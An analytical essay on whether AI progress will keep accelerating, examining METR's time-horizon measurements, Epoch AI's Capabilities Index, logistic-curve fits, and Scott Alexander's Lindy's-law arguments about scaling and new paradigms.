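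METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since built a measure of that kind. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task, mostly in programming and research. It then uses each model's results to fit a curve that gives the model's probability of success on tasks of any length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, not that the model itself works for an hour.

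| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026, and a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* also gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase a year. It warns that the tasks measure coding, which developers concentrate on.

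The assumed doubling time makes a large difference within three years. Starting from 16 hours, doubling every seven months gives about 570 hours after three years, or 14 working weeks. Doubling every four months gives more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years.

The measurements are also less precise than they look on the chart. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks. It also shows how the fitted curve can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks that take an expert one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on all the two-to-four-hour tasks pulled the curve down.

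METR reported in January that it had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do, and in May it said that scores above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If later models also score around 16 hours, this could be because the test is saturated rather than because progress has stopped.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. It uses a statistical model to estimate an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the scores. Two systems that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared on one scale, as long as other systems' scores link their benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can replace it.

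The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the growth rate almost doubled around April 2024, to about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra it was about 16 points a year, so growth had not slowed by September 2026.

The index supports METR's finding that progress sped up in 2024, and it covers much more varied tasks. The two trends aren't fully independent, since the same companies and methods produced both. A point on the index also has no meaning outside it, and no particular score corresponds to general reasoning, so the index can't show whether progress will hit a roadblock, at 200 or at any other score.

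### S-shaped curves

No exponential trend lasts forever. Many follow an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, grows fastest at a midpoint called the inflection point, and then levels off.

The early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. When the exponential that best matches its start reaches *E*, a logistic curve with ceiling *C* reaches *CE*/(*C* + *E*). The percentage by which it falls short of the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. With a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, the logistic curve is at 31 minutes when the exponential is at 32, and at about 506 when the exponential is at 1,024. METR's estimates are too uncertain to reveal a gap of 3% or even 10%, so a bend would be noticeable only after the trend had reached a substantial share of its ceiling.

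In *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), a team from the Wharton business school fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point was in June 2025, although METR had said that such fits put it far in the future. The team also proposed a second model, in which ability is the product of basic skill and reasoning skill, and each follows its own S-shaped curve. This model matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The team left it to others to judge how likely such a breakthrough is.

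The simple logistic curve has predicted later results poorly. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best model of August 2025 had a time horizon of 214 minutes, so a curve with an inflection in June 2025 should level off at around seven hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Even allowing for METR's wide margins of error, that estimate is hard to reconcile with an inflection in mid-2025.

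The second model is still possible because time horizons can't yet distinguish it from the exponential. The two diverge at about the point where METR's tasks stop giving reliable results. The Wharton team stressed that they had tested both models only on the data used to fit them, and offered a plausible alternative "rather than a definitive rebuttal". *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* supports their caution, finding that four reasonable models fit METR's data about equally well but make very different predictions.

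### Alexander's case from Lindy's law

The writer Scott Alexander criticised the Wharton curve in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone examines it. He gives two more examples of this mistake. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that the fall in birth rates would soon slow, and official energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off when it didn't.

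Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it, as an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a type of jet engine. He thinks people who don't understand the causes should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of scaling from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

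The 22% comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that something now seven years old reaches a total age of *t* years is 7/*t*.

1. The probability that the trend reaches an age of nine years is 7/9, or 78%.
2. The probability that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.
3. It has an even chance of reaching 14, because 7/14 is one half. Seven more years is therefore the median.
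4. The mean is infinite. To calculate it, one adds up the chances of surviving each further stretch of time, and these shrink so slowly that the total grows without limit.

"On average" is the wrong phrase for this distribution. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that either the mean or the median remaining lifetime can always equal the age so far, but not both. If the mean does, the probability that a seven-year-old trend reaches age *t* is (7/*t*)² instead. The trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining lifetime is less than three years.

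The starting date makes an even bigger difference. The faster growth that began in 2024 is two years old, so Lindy's law gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two. The improvement of speech recognition and other learned tasks since 1995 has a 6% chance of ending in that time. Applied to the absence of AGI since 1956, the same rule gives a median of 70 more years without it. Lindy's law doesn't determine which of these trends a forecaster should extend.

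### Whether the law applies to growth

Lindy's law applies only to some kinds of things. A book in print for 300 years will probably outlast one published three years ago, but a 90-year-old won't outlive a child. Applying the law to AI requires a reason to think that growth trends are more like books than people. Ord describes how the pattern can arise.

1. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year. Its age then carries no information about its future, just as old radioactive atoms are no more likely to decay than new ones.
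2. Suppose also that nobody knows this yearly chance, and that every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely.
3. If the trend lasts, high values become less plausible, because they would probably have ended it already.
4. Averaged over the remaining possibilities, the chance of surviving to a much later time *t* becomes proportional to 1/*t*. That is the distribution Alexander uses.

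The trend itself doesn't get any sturdier in this story. People just learn that it was probably sturdy all along.

Ord shows that a long past can still predict a long future when the yearly chance of ending rises, provided it doesn't rise exponentially. Human lifespans don't meet this condition, because the risk of dying grows exponentially in old age. AI progress may not meet it either, because developers have used about four times as much computing power each year as the year before. If the risk of running out of money, electricity or chips grows in proportion, a long record of progress is no longer a good sign that it will continue.

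Alexander could answer that anyone who makes this objection is no longer treating AI as a mystery and should provide a proper model of spending and algorithms. He notes that forecasters who have built such models think the current rate can continue for another few years. The demand is fair, but it means the 22% is useful only to people who know nothing about the causes, and most participants in the debate know something. His argument succeeds against critics who predict an early plateau merely because all growth ends, but it gives no strong reason to expect seven more years.

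### Waiting for a new paradigm

Some sceptics think language models will level off well short of AGI and that going further will take a new paradigm, a design as different from today's as the transformer was from its predecessors. They often conclude that AGI must be far away. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that this doesn't follow, even if they are right about language models.

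He applies the same rule to the time since the last breakthrough. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine more years. For something as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it is 16. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be no more than a third as long, which is three years for an advance like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning. People who expect language models to reach AGI without a new paradigm often give similar dates.

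Alexander adds that a new design would catch up quickly because the data centres now exist. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up. If scaling ever stalls, he expects companies to try the many proposals they already have and progress to resume after "a few months of confusion".

This last claim is too optimistic. Retrieval scores stayed flat for about ten years while researchers kept publishing new ideas. AI companies now have far more money and staff than retrieval researchers did, so a stall might be shorter, but one of only a few months would be remarkable. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning. His example of air speed also counts against the claim, because nobody was willing to pay for a faster kind of engine and the record has stood for decades.

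His 25% is also the chance of *some* advance as large as the transformer, but the sceptics mean one that removes a particular roadblock. If only half of such advances would remove it, the chance falls to about 12%. If AGI needs two new ideas in succession, the chance is lower still.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raises a more specific objection, crediting the researcher Steven Byrnes. Language models begin by imitating text, and Byrnes argues that a system built this way can't learn continually. If he is right, developers may have to start again with a different kind of learning, and today's models would be of limited help. Other readers disagree, and nobody has shown which side is right. These readers say that models already learn by trial and error as well as by imitation, and that companies may have neglected continual learning because they replace their models every few months anyway.

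Even so, Alexander's main point holds. A proof that language models can never reach AGI would not show how long it will take to find something better, so a critic who concludes that AGI is decades away needs separate evidence about the speed of research. In the history of speech recognition, retrieval, translation and image recognition, some waits lasted a few years and others more than a decade, which is too wide a range to support a confident forecast in either direction.
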